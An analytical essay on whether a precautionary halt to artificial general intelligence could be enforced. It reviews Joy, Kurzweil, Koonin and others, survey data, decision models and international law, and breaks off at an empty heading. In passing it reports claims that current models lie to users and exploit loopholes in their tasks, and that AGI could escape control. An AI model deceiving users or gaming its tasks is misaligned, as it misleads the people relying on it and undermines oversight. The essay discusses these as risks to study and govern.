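# The precautionary principle and artificial general intelligence: can relinquishment or a blanket halt be enforced?

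## What are precaution, relinquishment and a blanket halt, and who judged them unenforceable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at about human level or better. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or searching the web. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some scientists fear that AGI, or a superintelligence that grows out of it, could do profound harm, up to human extinction, and some people conclude that nobody should build AGI while that fear remains. Many writers over the years have replied that no authority could enforce such a ban. Whether a ban could be enforced is a separate question from whether it would be wise.

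### The basic terms

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a possible serious harm before scientists have established that harm. Ordinary prevention relies on estimates of how likely the damage is and what it would cost to avoid, while precaution is meant for cases where nobody can make those estimates with confidence. The University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* gives a definition from European Union law, under which a policy or action that might harm the public or the environment should not go ahead while scientists still disagree about it. That wording is closer to the strong version, which forbids an activity until someone shows it to be safe. The weak version only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for not taking reasonable protective measures.

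Prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have applied the precautionary principle to their own field. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* argues that with so much at stake and so much unknown, rational decision-making leads to the principle, and adds that the world is not following it. The principle doesn't specify the protective action, which might be a safety test, a licence, a slower pace or a complete stop.

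Relinquishment means giving up, by choice or agreement, the pursuit of a technology and of the knowledge that leads to it. A laboratory, a country or the whole world can relinquish a line of research. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up only specified dangerous parts of a technology while continuing general work on it.

A blanket halt is a binding ban on all development towards AGI by anyone, for a fixed or indefinite period. Because it binds people who would rather continue, doubts about enforcement matter more for it than for voluntary restraint. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This would forbid less than a halt to all work towards AGI.

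Verification means finding out whether the parties to a rule are keeping it. Enforcement includes verification and adds penalties or force that make breaking the rule unattractive or impossible. A regime can fail because nobody is able to punish the violators it catches, or because violators expect never to be caught, in which case even heavy penalties do little to deter them.

### Joy's proposal

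People called for a stop to machines before computers existed. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, urged people to declare war to the death on all machines.

The modern argument starts with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) asked people to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He meant genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics. Under robotics he included machines as intelligent as people, which he thought advances in computing power might make possible by 2030.

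Joy's reasons were based on how the newer technologies differed from twentieth-century weapons. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy argued that the newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so small groups or even individuals could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-replicating organism or robot might also multiply beyond anyone's control. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, under competitive pressure and with little incentive to publicise the dangers.

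Joy considered alternatives before settling on relinquishment. He thought moving part of humanity into space would abandon most people, and that the danger might follow those who left. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed defending against runaway nanotechnology with a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought defences against the other technologies would come too late, and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

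Joy thought relinquishment would have to be verified, which he called "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and he took the abandonment of biological weapons as his model. He argued that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been fairly easy to verify because military and commercial uses were reasonably separable, and monitors could detect tests and measure radioactivity. Military and commercial uses of the new technologies are harder to separate, so Joy expected verification on an unprecedented scale, covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. Companies would have to open up work they regarded as proprietary, presumably in exchange for new forms of intellectual property protection. Scientists and engineers would need a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to blow the whistle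 despite serious personal consequences.

Joy was most alarmed that the work needs no large facilities and that ideas can be copied freely, but these same features would leave an inspector with little to find. He did not resolve this tension, in which the more accurate his account of the danger is, the harder his remedy becomes. He also did not say which research in each field would have to stop, writing that people would first have to agree on what they wanted and where they were headed. When he called the problem "not an unsolvable" one, he was expressing a hope supported by an analogy, and the mechanism still had to be designed.

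### From Kurzweil to Bess

The inventor Ray Kurzweil helped prompt Joy's worries in a hotel bar conversation that opens Joy's essay. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers, including that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He rejected what he understood to be Joy's solution, which was to halt whole fields.

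His moral argument was that broad relinquishment would mean telling millions of people with cancer that work on their treatments had been cancelled because someone might one day misuse the same methods. He also argued that it was not feasible. Nanotechnology, he argued, results from a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology, and many groups pursue it for different ends, so a government could not stop it by closing a single project. Anyone who dropped out would also lose ground to competitors, so relinquishing technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Finally, a ban on a broad field would push the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation, and would leave the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, with a monopoly on the expertise.

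The economic argument applies only to a country that gives up a technology alone. If every country gave it up together, none would fall behind, and the worry would be that some might cheat. The claim that a ban would drive work underground assumes that hidden work could continue at close to its former pace, which depends on how much equipment and how many people it requires. Kurzweil gave no example of a ban that had this result. His main example was the computer virus, which he thought the world had contained through evolving defences, with harm amounting to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. This is evidence about living with a dangerous technology, but it doesn't show what would have happened under a ban.

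Kurzweil did endorse fine-grained relinquishment, citing a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists refrain from making physical entities able to replicate themselves in a natural environment. He said he and Joy differed on granularity, meaning how large a piece of technology people can and should give up. Granularity matters for AGI because it is not obvious whether AGI is a broad field, like nanotechnology, or a specific dangerous product within AI.

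A decade later, the legal scholar John McGinnis applied the argument to AI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he wanted governments to support "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not endanger humans, so that it would arrive before more dangerous kinds. He judged the alternatives, relinquishment and regulation of the kinds of AI thought harmful, to be infeasible. He argued that AI is so central to modern military power that giving it up or holding it back would empower the worst nations on earth. He also saw a drawback to delay, since AI could help people analyse the risks of other fast-moving technologies such as biotechnology.

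McGinnis argues that limits on AI would not work, and that they would do harm because states that respected them would lose ground to states that did not. These two claims need separate support. The harm follows only if compliance is uneven, so his warning about hostile states depends on the prior judgement that those states would refuse to join or would cheat.

Later academic work on AGI risk did not always go as far. A survey of the proposed responses found relinquishment not viable, but it counted regulation among the most promising short-term measures, along with confining AGI systems, designing them to be easier to control from outside, and merging humans with machines. On that view, governments can still usefully constrain how people build the technology.

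In 2013 the documentary maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a book on the subject for general readers. According to a Scientific American review of the same title, the book describes at length the economic and military pressures driving AI forward. The reviewer, an acquaintance of Barrat's who had done research on AGI, thought that people could harness those pressures and prevent the building of dangerous AI, because human extinction is in nobody's interest. This is the most direct reply to the argument from competition. If the danger is that AGI escapes everyone's control, a state that builds it secretly is putting itself at risk too. But this reply would persuade only leaders who believe in the danger, and the reviewer noted that most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

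Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, was more resigned. He wrote that it would be a welcome achievement if humankind kept postponing AGI until someone could guarantee its safety, but that the historical record suggests nobody should count on it. He doubted that such a guarantee would ever be possible, in which case the postponement would be permanent. Bess also expected AGI to arrive through a messy series of small improvements that gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. That would make a ban on AGI hard to apply, because no single improvement would cross the line.

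### Koonin's three problems

The fullest recent statement of the case comes from Steven Koonin, a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University and a former Under Secretary for Science in the US Department of Energy. In *Regulating AI Development*, a June working paper, Koonin (2026) distinguishes rules on how people use AI from rules on the development of more capable systems, which calls to "regulate AI" tend to merge. Rules on use within a country, in hiring, lending or medicine for example, are feasible and already under way. Rules on development face three obstacles, which he calls the verification problem, the self-interest problem and the beneficial applications problem. He is arguing against comprehensive control of development in general, but his objections apply at least as strongly to a blanket halt, because it is the most demanding form of such control.

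The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, can do its job because it can inspect enrichment plants, reactors, and materials that move through supply chains. Koonin argues that AI development has no equivalent, which makes a halt hard to verify. A data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that serves advertising or forecasts the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds and send it anywhere. The main methods are openly published, and for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

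He ranks the technologies by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear weapons are the easiest. Biological weapons are in between, because companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, large trials need human or animal subjects, and a state that plans an attack may vaccinate its own population beforehand. AI is the hardest, because it doesn't involve DNA sequences that can be screened or trials that can be observed.

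His example is training a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a rented cluster of computers, which he says nobody could tell apart from weather forecasting. Such a model is modest, and the ease of hiding its training does not show that anyone could hide the much larger effort a first AGI might require. The argument that compliance cannot be verified is therefore more convincing for copying existing models and training modest ones than for creating the most advanced ones.

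The self-interest problem concerns what states do once restraint requires large sacrifices. Koonin mainly compares AI restraint with climate agreements, which have fallen far short of their ambitions because the costs of cutting emissions are immediate and fall on identifiable groups, while the benefits are diffuse, distant and shared with free riders. He expects AI to be worse because countries would forgo military as well as economic advantages, and these would grow as AI became more decisive in war. Compliance would also be uneven, since open societies would visibly keep an agreement while authoritarian states with opaque research programmes could treat it as optional. This last point depends on the verification problem, because the asymmetry would shrink if outsiders could observe those programmes reliably, though states would still be tempted to leave the agreement openly.

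The beneficial applications problem concerns domestic politics. A country that gives up AI development forgoes better diagnosis, faster drug discovery, higher crop yields and economic growth, whereas one that gives up nuclear weapons forgoes a means of mass destruction. In Koonin's account, the opponents of restraint are therefore oncologists, farmers and teachers rather than defence contractors. He concludes that restraint probably cannot be sustained, whatever the terms of a treaty. He considers the objection that AI is already unpopular with much of the American public, and answers that people mostly object to how companies and agencies use AI and to its demand for energy, and much less to American leadership in development. The problem would be smaller for a narrow ban that left existing medical and scientific systems alone, but how much smaller depends on whether the next round of benefits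 needs AGI or only better narrow tools.

Koonin recommends domestic transparency, stronger defences and agreements on a few narrow uses, and he acknowledges that colleagues disagree about how much more governance is achievable. In a separate Hoover paper, the historian Niall Ferguson argues for a rapid détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

### The argument in numbered form

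These writers emphasize different points, and none of them sets out the whole argument from start to finish. The argument below combines their points and makes the step about secrecy explicit.

1. Nobody can define the forbidden thing precisely enough. AGI shades into ordinary AI, and the same research serves both.
2. The parties to a halt gain by defecting, that is, by breaking the shared restraint while others keep it.
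3. Secrecy hides defection. Companies and armed forces already conceal their most valuable work, so concealment in itself gives nothing away.
4. Inspectors cannot find a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the authority or treaty partners meant to oversee it.
5. No comparable ban has lasted.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a halt to AGI is unenforceable.

The premises support one another. A vague definition (premise 1) makes inspection harder, since inspectors need to know what counts as a violation. The gain from defection (premise 2) matters most where a violator can expect to escape detection or punishment. Premise 3 concerns what developers can conceal, and premise 4 concerns what overseers can still discover, since purchases, staff or electricity use may reveal a secret project. Premise 5 is a generalisation from history, and its weight depends on which earlier bans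 count as comparable. Koonin's beneficial applications problem strengthens premise 2, but it also suggests that a halt could end without any cheating if voters or governments tire of it and repeal it. The following sections test each premise.

"Unenforceable" can mean that enforcement is impossible, that it does too much harm, or that some people will evade it. McGinnis's "infeasible" is closest to the first meaning. Kurzweil's talk of economic suicide fits the second, as do the losses of privacy and commercial secrecy that Joy was prepared to accept. Evasion is a weaker objection, because people evade almost every law, and Koonin himself credits nuclear inspection with partial success although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time. How much evasion a halt to AGI could withstand depends on its purpose. A halt meant to buy a decade for safety research could survive some cheating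 if the cheats made slow progress, but one meant to ensure that nobody ever builds AGI would fail as soon as a covert project succeeded.

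## Is "stop whenever some scientists fear a profound harm" a workable rule?

People who want a blanket halt often argue that nobody should build AGI while some scientists fear it could do profound harm. The wording of this rule matters for enforcement because it determines when a halt begins, what would end it and how much the halt has to achieve.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same structure. A damage condition sets how bad the possible harm must be, and a knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. If both conditions are met, the principle requires a remedy, such as a ban, regulation or money for research into alternatives. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) takes this structure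 as its starting point.

Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle differ in which harms they cover and what they require. The Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known weak version, covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, agreed on a stronger version. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Critics often take this to mean that the proposer must prove safety with certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls that a misconception, since the proposer must prove safety only up to some threshold. How demanding the principle is then depends on where that threshold lies.

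The "some scientists" rule combines a strict damage condition with a very loose knowledge condition and the most severe remedy. It is narrower than the Wingspread text because it ignores minor harms. But most versions depend on the state of the evidence, whereas this one depends on how scientists feel about it. The closest official text is a declaration from a 1990s European conference on the seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity whose worst case is serious. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes that declaration as an example of the strong version, which he rejects. He still assumes that defenders of the strong version want some minimum of scientific plausibility. He writes that no one thinks it enough if "someone, somewhere" urges that a risk deserves attention, though under the AGI rule,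 read literally, that would be enough.

Manson objected to rules with such a low bar. He described a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies the remedy, and compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment gives people enough reason to believe in God. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe, so the mere possibility of catastrophe equally supports taking the precaution and not taking it.

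A workable rule therefore has to disregard some fears. But Turner and Hartzell point out that a rule can also set the bar for evidence too high. The more evidence it requires before it applies, the less useful it is under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for.

### How many scientists?

Suppose 1,000 scientists study a harmless technology, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is profoundly dangerous. The chance that all 1,000 avoid the mistake is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 99.3%. A rule that halts a technology whenever a single scientist raises an alarm would stop nearly every technology studied this widely, harmless or not, so a halt would be almost no evidence of danger.

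If the rule requires warnings from 20 scientists, a mistaken halt becomes very unlikely. On average five scientists would be mistaken, and the chance that 20 or more would be is about one in three million. But the rule would also miss real dangers that few people recognise. If the technology is dangerous but each scientist has only a 1% chance of recognising the danger, the rule would trigger a halt about 0.3% of the time. If each has a 3% chance, it would do so about 98% of the time. Missed warnings gave rise to the precautionary principle: regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease.

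These figures assume that scientists make their mistakes independently. In reality they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often work for the same few employers. At the opposite extreme, all their errors would have a common source. Suppose that one time in 20 a persuasive but mistaken argument spreads through the field and convinces each scientist with a probability of 10%, and that the rest of the time nobody errs. Each scientist's overall chance of a false alarm is still 0.5%, but when the argument spreads it convinces about 100 people, so both triggers give a false alarm one time in 20. That is much better than before for the single-voice trigger but much worse for the 20-voice trigger, which previously gave a false alarm one time in three million. If about half of the error is shared and half is independent, the single-voice trigger gives a false alarm about 92% of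 the time and the 20-voice trigger about 2.5%.

Counting the scientists who fear a harm protects against isolated mistakes but does little about shared ones. Scientists with the same blind spot or a common financial interest in the technology may also all fail to warn of a harm. A better trigger would depend on whether the worried scientists reached their view by different routes, and on the quality of their arguments.

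The same arithmetic applies to ending a halt. The late-2025 statement on superintelligence makes "broad scientific consensus" on safety a condition for lifting its prohibition. If the condition were unanimity, and each of 1,000 scientists had an independent 0.5% chance of objecting wrongly, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one objection would keep the halt in place after the danger had gone. Requiring only "broad" consensus avoids this, but the statement doesn't specify how much dissent it allows.

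### What AI researchers say about extinction

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Many of the questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is somewhat more than AGI requires. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

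The research group that ran the survey used four versions of the extinction question and gave each respondent two of them. The median answer was 5% on three versions and 10% on the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Using several versions guards against the effect of any single wording, but it doesn't address Thomas Dietterich's complaint, reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey as a whole pushed people towards thinking about catastrophe. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, and he declined after reading the questions. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which eases concerns about bias by age or region. It is less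 reassuring about bias by attitude, because people who find the topic silly may be less inclined to answer.

Researchers gave a very different impression when asked an open question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of the answers named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control (making AI act as people intend). Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, and the figures support that. They don't contradict the earlier survey, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

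Either survey would meet a threshold of 20 in 1,000. The London figure for existential risk alone is about 34 in 1,000. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, even if we use the lower figure of 38% and assume that every researcher who didn't reply sees no danger, about 5% of those invited, or 50 in 1,000, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Isolated errors cannot plausibly explain numbers this high, though a shared error could. If the threshold were instead a majority of researchers seeing at least a 10% chance, whether it was met would depend on how the question was worded.

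The reliability of the percentages is doubtful. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. People whose answers shift by about 70 years with the phrasing are unlikely to have a firm basis for telling a 5% chance of extinction from a 1% or a 15% chance.

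A trigger based on evidence gives a less clear result than one based on numbers of people. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, judges that AI plainly meets the damage condition but doubts that experts agree enough to meet the knowledge condition. The philosopher David Resnik has proposed an easier standard, under which a threat must be plausible but need not be probable. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments such as analogy, precedent or explanatory power support it. AGI meets this standard. Developers train AI systems without being able to specify in detail what the systems will do, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. But the step from this behaviour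 to human extinction is an extrapolation, so AGI would not meet a trigger that required an established causal path.

Evidence can be strong enough to justify some precaution without being strong enough to justify a halt. Sunstein suggests that the response should grow with the evidence: weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI as an existential threat, but it acknowledges that most experts who give warning say only that nobody can rule out catastrophe, not that it is likely. That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't by itself show that the most drastic action available is the right one.

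### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids every option. A ban on genetically modified crops, for example, removes a possible danger to ecosystems but may also deprive very poor people of cheap food. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on vivid dangers without asking how probable they are.

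Halting AGI development has its own risks. People would die of diseases that AGI might have helped to cure. McGinnis also warns of hostile states and dangerous biotechnology. A rule that counted all these risks would forbid halting development as well as continuing it.

The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Alan Randall, is that most people defend a different version of the principle from the one Sunstein attacks. His argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the rule and that the risks of acting and not acting are roughly equal. If only a threat of extinction counts, slower medical progress doesn't trigger the rule, and the rule favours a halt. But this reply works only if the rule also sets a high standard of evidence for the threat. Someone will always fear that a halt could end in extinction too, perhaps because the great powers go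 to war over enforcing it or because a world without AGI cannot stop an engineered pandemic. A rule that lets one scientist's fear forbid AGI would also let one scientist's fear forbid the halt. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the "some scientists" rule as stated, but not stricter versions.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version because it shifts the burden of proving safety to firms, which then have to research the risks of their own products. An AI developer that has to demonstrate safety before proceeding has a reason to look for evidence it might otherwise prefer not to find. The rule works as a licensing system if developers can meet the standard of proof, but it could become a permanent ban if the standard is a guarantee of safety, which Bess doubts anyone can give.

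### Worst cases, ruin and proportion

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to say when it makes sense to choose by looking only at the worst case. The rule for doing so, called maximin, tells people to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Gardiner's example, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. As a general policy maximin is absurdly timid, since it would reject a large and nearly certain gain to avoid a tiny chance of a slightly worse loss. Gardiner, adapting the political philosopher John Rawls, limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

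- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject have outcomes they could not accept;
- the threats are realistic.

AGI fits most of these conditions fairly well. Nobody has reliable probabilities, extinction is unacceptable, and the threat is at least plausible. The problem is the potential gains. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, objects that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety, which people care about a great deal. He also notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two examples for which philosophers once recommended maximin, now look badly out of date. Bengio replies to the argument from benefits that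 even a quick doubling of life expectancy would not justify a risk that everyone dies, and that slowing down might only delay a cure for cancer somewhat. His reply supports a temporary halt better than a permanent one, which would forgo the benefits altogether.

Sunstein ultimately concedes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as an example. An article in Lawfare goes further and calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin, provided that regulation reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk.

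That proviso matters because Gardiner's argument depends on the cautious option guaranteeing an acceptable minimum. A halt that everyone keeps provides that guarantee, at least for AGI. If people can evade the halt, its worst case is that someone builds AGI in secret and loses control of it, which is as bad as the worst case without a halt. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer the halt, because it compares only how bad the worst outcomes are, not how likely they are.

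Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that some losses, which they called "ruin", should fall outside ordinary cost-benefit analysis because nobody can recover from them. A gambler who loses a tenth of his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it can't bet again, however good the later bets would have been. Repetition increases the risk. If each of 100 experiments carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance that at least one ends in ruin is about 63%. Taleb and colleagues also held, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that the lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks", because models of complex systems include only what scientists can see.

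The argument from ruin fits AGI better than it fits genetically modified crops, its main example. Extinction is irreversible, and if developers keep training more capable systems, each new one may add to the risk. But risk also accumulates under a halt that covert developers can evade. If they have a 2% chance each year of building AGI, the chance that they succeed within 50 years is about 64%. The argument therefore gives much less support to such a halt if it has to last indefinitely than if it only buys time for safety research.

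The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes choosing between versions of the principle by adjusting the harm, the knowledge condition and the precaution to one another. A version must be consistent, meaning that it does not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it. The choice must also be efficient, meaning that people pick the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. To apply this method, they first set a safety target, then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice.

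For AGI, the target might be preventing human extinction. The single-voice trigger fails the consistency test because some experts fear catastrophe from a halt. A trigger that requires serious scientific support would pass if the case for catastrophe from AGI is better supported than the case for catastrophe from halting. It probably is for a halt that the major powers have agreed to, but this is much less clear if one power would have to impose the halt on another by force. The efficiency test is then whether a less burdensome measure would meet the same target, such as a ban on superintelligence alone or a limit on the largest training runs. On Steel's terms, a blanket halt is justified only if it would meet the target and narrower measures would not.

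### When a halt is worth its cost

Gardiner's argument, the argument from ruin and Steel's test all depend on how much danger the halt removes. A simple formula makes the dependence explicit. Let q be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of the halt, including lost benefits and the burden of enforcement. Let r be the share of the risk that the halt removes, so that r is 1 for a halt that removes all of it and 0 for one that makes no difference. Without a halt the expected harm is q × H. With a halt it is (1 − r) × q × H, and people also pay C. The halt is worth its cost only if

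r × q × H > C.

Suppose q is 5%, the median answer to most versions of the survey question, and H is the death of 8 billion people. The expected loss without a halt is then 400 million lives. Suppose also, for illustration, that a halt would delay medical advances that would have saved 40 million people.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Expected lives saved from catastrophe | Net result after the cost of 40 million |
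|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 million | +360 million |
| 0.5 | 200 million | +160 million |
| 0.1 | 40 million | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 million | −20 million |
| 0 | 0 | −40 million |
| −0.2 | −80 million | −120 million |

On these numbers, a halt breaks even if it removes a tenth of the risk, so showing that some people would evade it doesn't prove it is a mistake. But the result is sensitive to q, the chance of catastrophe. If q were 0.5%, only a perfect halt would break even.

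r is the fraction of the risk that a halt removes, which can differ greatly from the proportion of developers who comply. If 99 developers out of 100 stop and the last one builds AGI almost as soon as the others would have, r may be close to zero. It can also be negative, when a halt stops careful developers and leaves careless ones to build AGI. Suppose AGI from a careful developer carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, AGI from a careless one carries a 10% chance, and the careful developer has a five-in-six chance of building it first. The overall risk is 5%. If only the careful developer stops, the risk rises to 10%, which makes r equal to −1 and adds 400 million expected deaths. Safety research during the delay could offset some or all of this increase. If it cut the careless developer's risk to 6%, r would be −0.2, and if it cut the risk to 4%, r would be +0.2.

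A partial halt would gain an uncertain amount of time. Scher and colleagues, who favour a worldwide halt, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

Some people would object that H should include the future generations who would never be born, which could make it thousands of times larger. Multiplying H by 1,000 lowers the break-even value of r in the example from 10% to 0.01%, so almost any halt that reduces the risk would be worthwhile. But it also multiplies the damage from a halt that increases the risk. The larger H is, the more the decision depends on whether r is above or below zero, which the size of the catastrophe does not determine.

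Raising r also affects C. More inspectors, wider surveillance and harsher penalties would make evasion harder, but they would also require more money, reduce privacy and increase the risk of conflict between states.

Bengio describes the case in which r equals 1. If the world had solved coordination perfectly, he writes, it would not strictly need to solve the problem of controlling AI, because "we could 'just' collectively apply the precautionary principle" and avoid dangerous experiments everywhere. But he immediately adds that humanity consists of billions of minds, with many countries and companies pursuing their own objectives. Even in his ideal case, people would need a threshold, because he would rule out any experiment with a "non-trivial" risk of creating uncontrolled AGI, and somebody would have to decide which risks are trivial.

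## Does the law already require precaution with AGI, and can it order a stop?

Governments and courts have decided how much evidence a precautionary rule needs and what it requires, mostly in disputes about pollution, food and public health. Some lawyers argue that the resulting rules already oblige states to act on the danger from AI.

### Principle 15 and "cost-effective measures"

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a weak version of the precautionary principle. It bars states from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is not a treaty, though the treaties on climate change and biodiversity contain similar wording. Principle 15 doesn't name any measure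 that states must take, and its text covers only the environment.

A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one would achieve the same protection, so an expensive precaution can still qualify. Cost-benefit analysis also requires the protection to be worth its price. Druzin and colleagues argue that the legal principle does not depend on this second test. They cite the European Commission's view in 2000 that economic cost-benefit analysis alone cannot settle whether a precaution is proportionate.

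If a licensing system and a blanket halt would each remove 90% of the risk from AGI, but the halt would cost ten times as much, the halt would not be cost-effective. If licensing removed only half of the risk, the halt might be cost-effective despite its price. Enforceability is also part of the legal test, because a halt that developers could easily evade would cost a great deal and protect few people, so it would have trouble passing.

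### The argument that states must regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law. Many environmental treaties include it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. In 2024 the tribunal advised that states must apply the precautionary approach when dealing with marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

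The article then argues that the principle reaches beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use it to protect health, and a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety lets members restrict products provisionally when evidence is insufficient. The General Court of the European Union has extended precaution to public health and consumer safety. Because the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, the article treats protection from AI as a natural extension. It also holds that alarm among leading AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

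Druzin and colleagues rely on the 2011 opinion to show that the precautionary principle requires regulation rather than merely permitting it. The opinion tied precaution to due diligence, a state's duty to take appropriate care over activities it is responsible for. The chamber held that this duty applies when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". That is close to Resnik's plausibility standard, which AGI meets.

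The last step uses the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. Human rights law binds states, not companies, but it requires states to protect people from threats that companies create. The duty also covers natural disasters and harm that activities in one country cause in another. The difficulty is how much evidence a state needs before the duty applies. In policing cases, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A disputed risk of extinction would probably fail that test.

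The article relies instead on guidance that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, adopted in 2019. The committee wrote that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. It explicitly endorsed precaution for environmental degradation and climate change. The European court has also found a duty to protect life around dangerous activities, such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI too. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers know how a reservoir floods a village and can tell a court what a careful government would have foreseen, while nobody understands as well how AI development could lead to extinction.

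### The authorities on the other side

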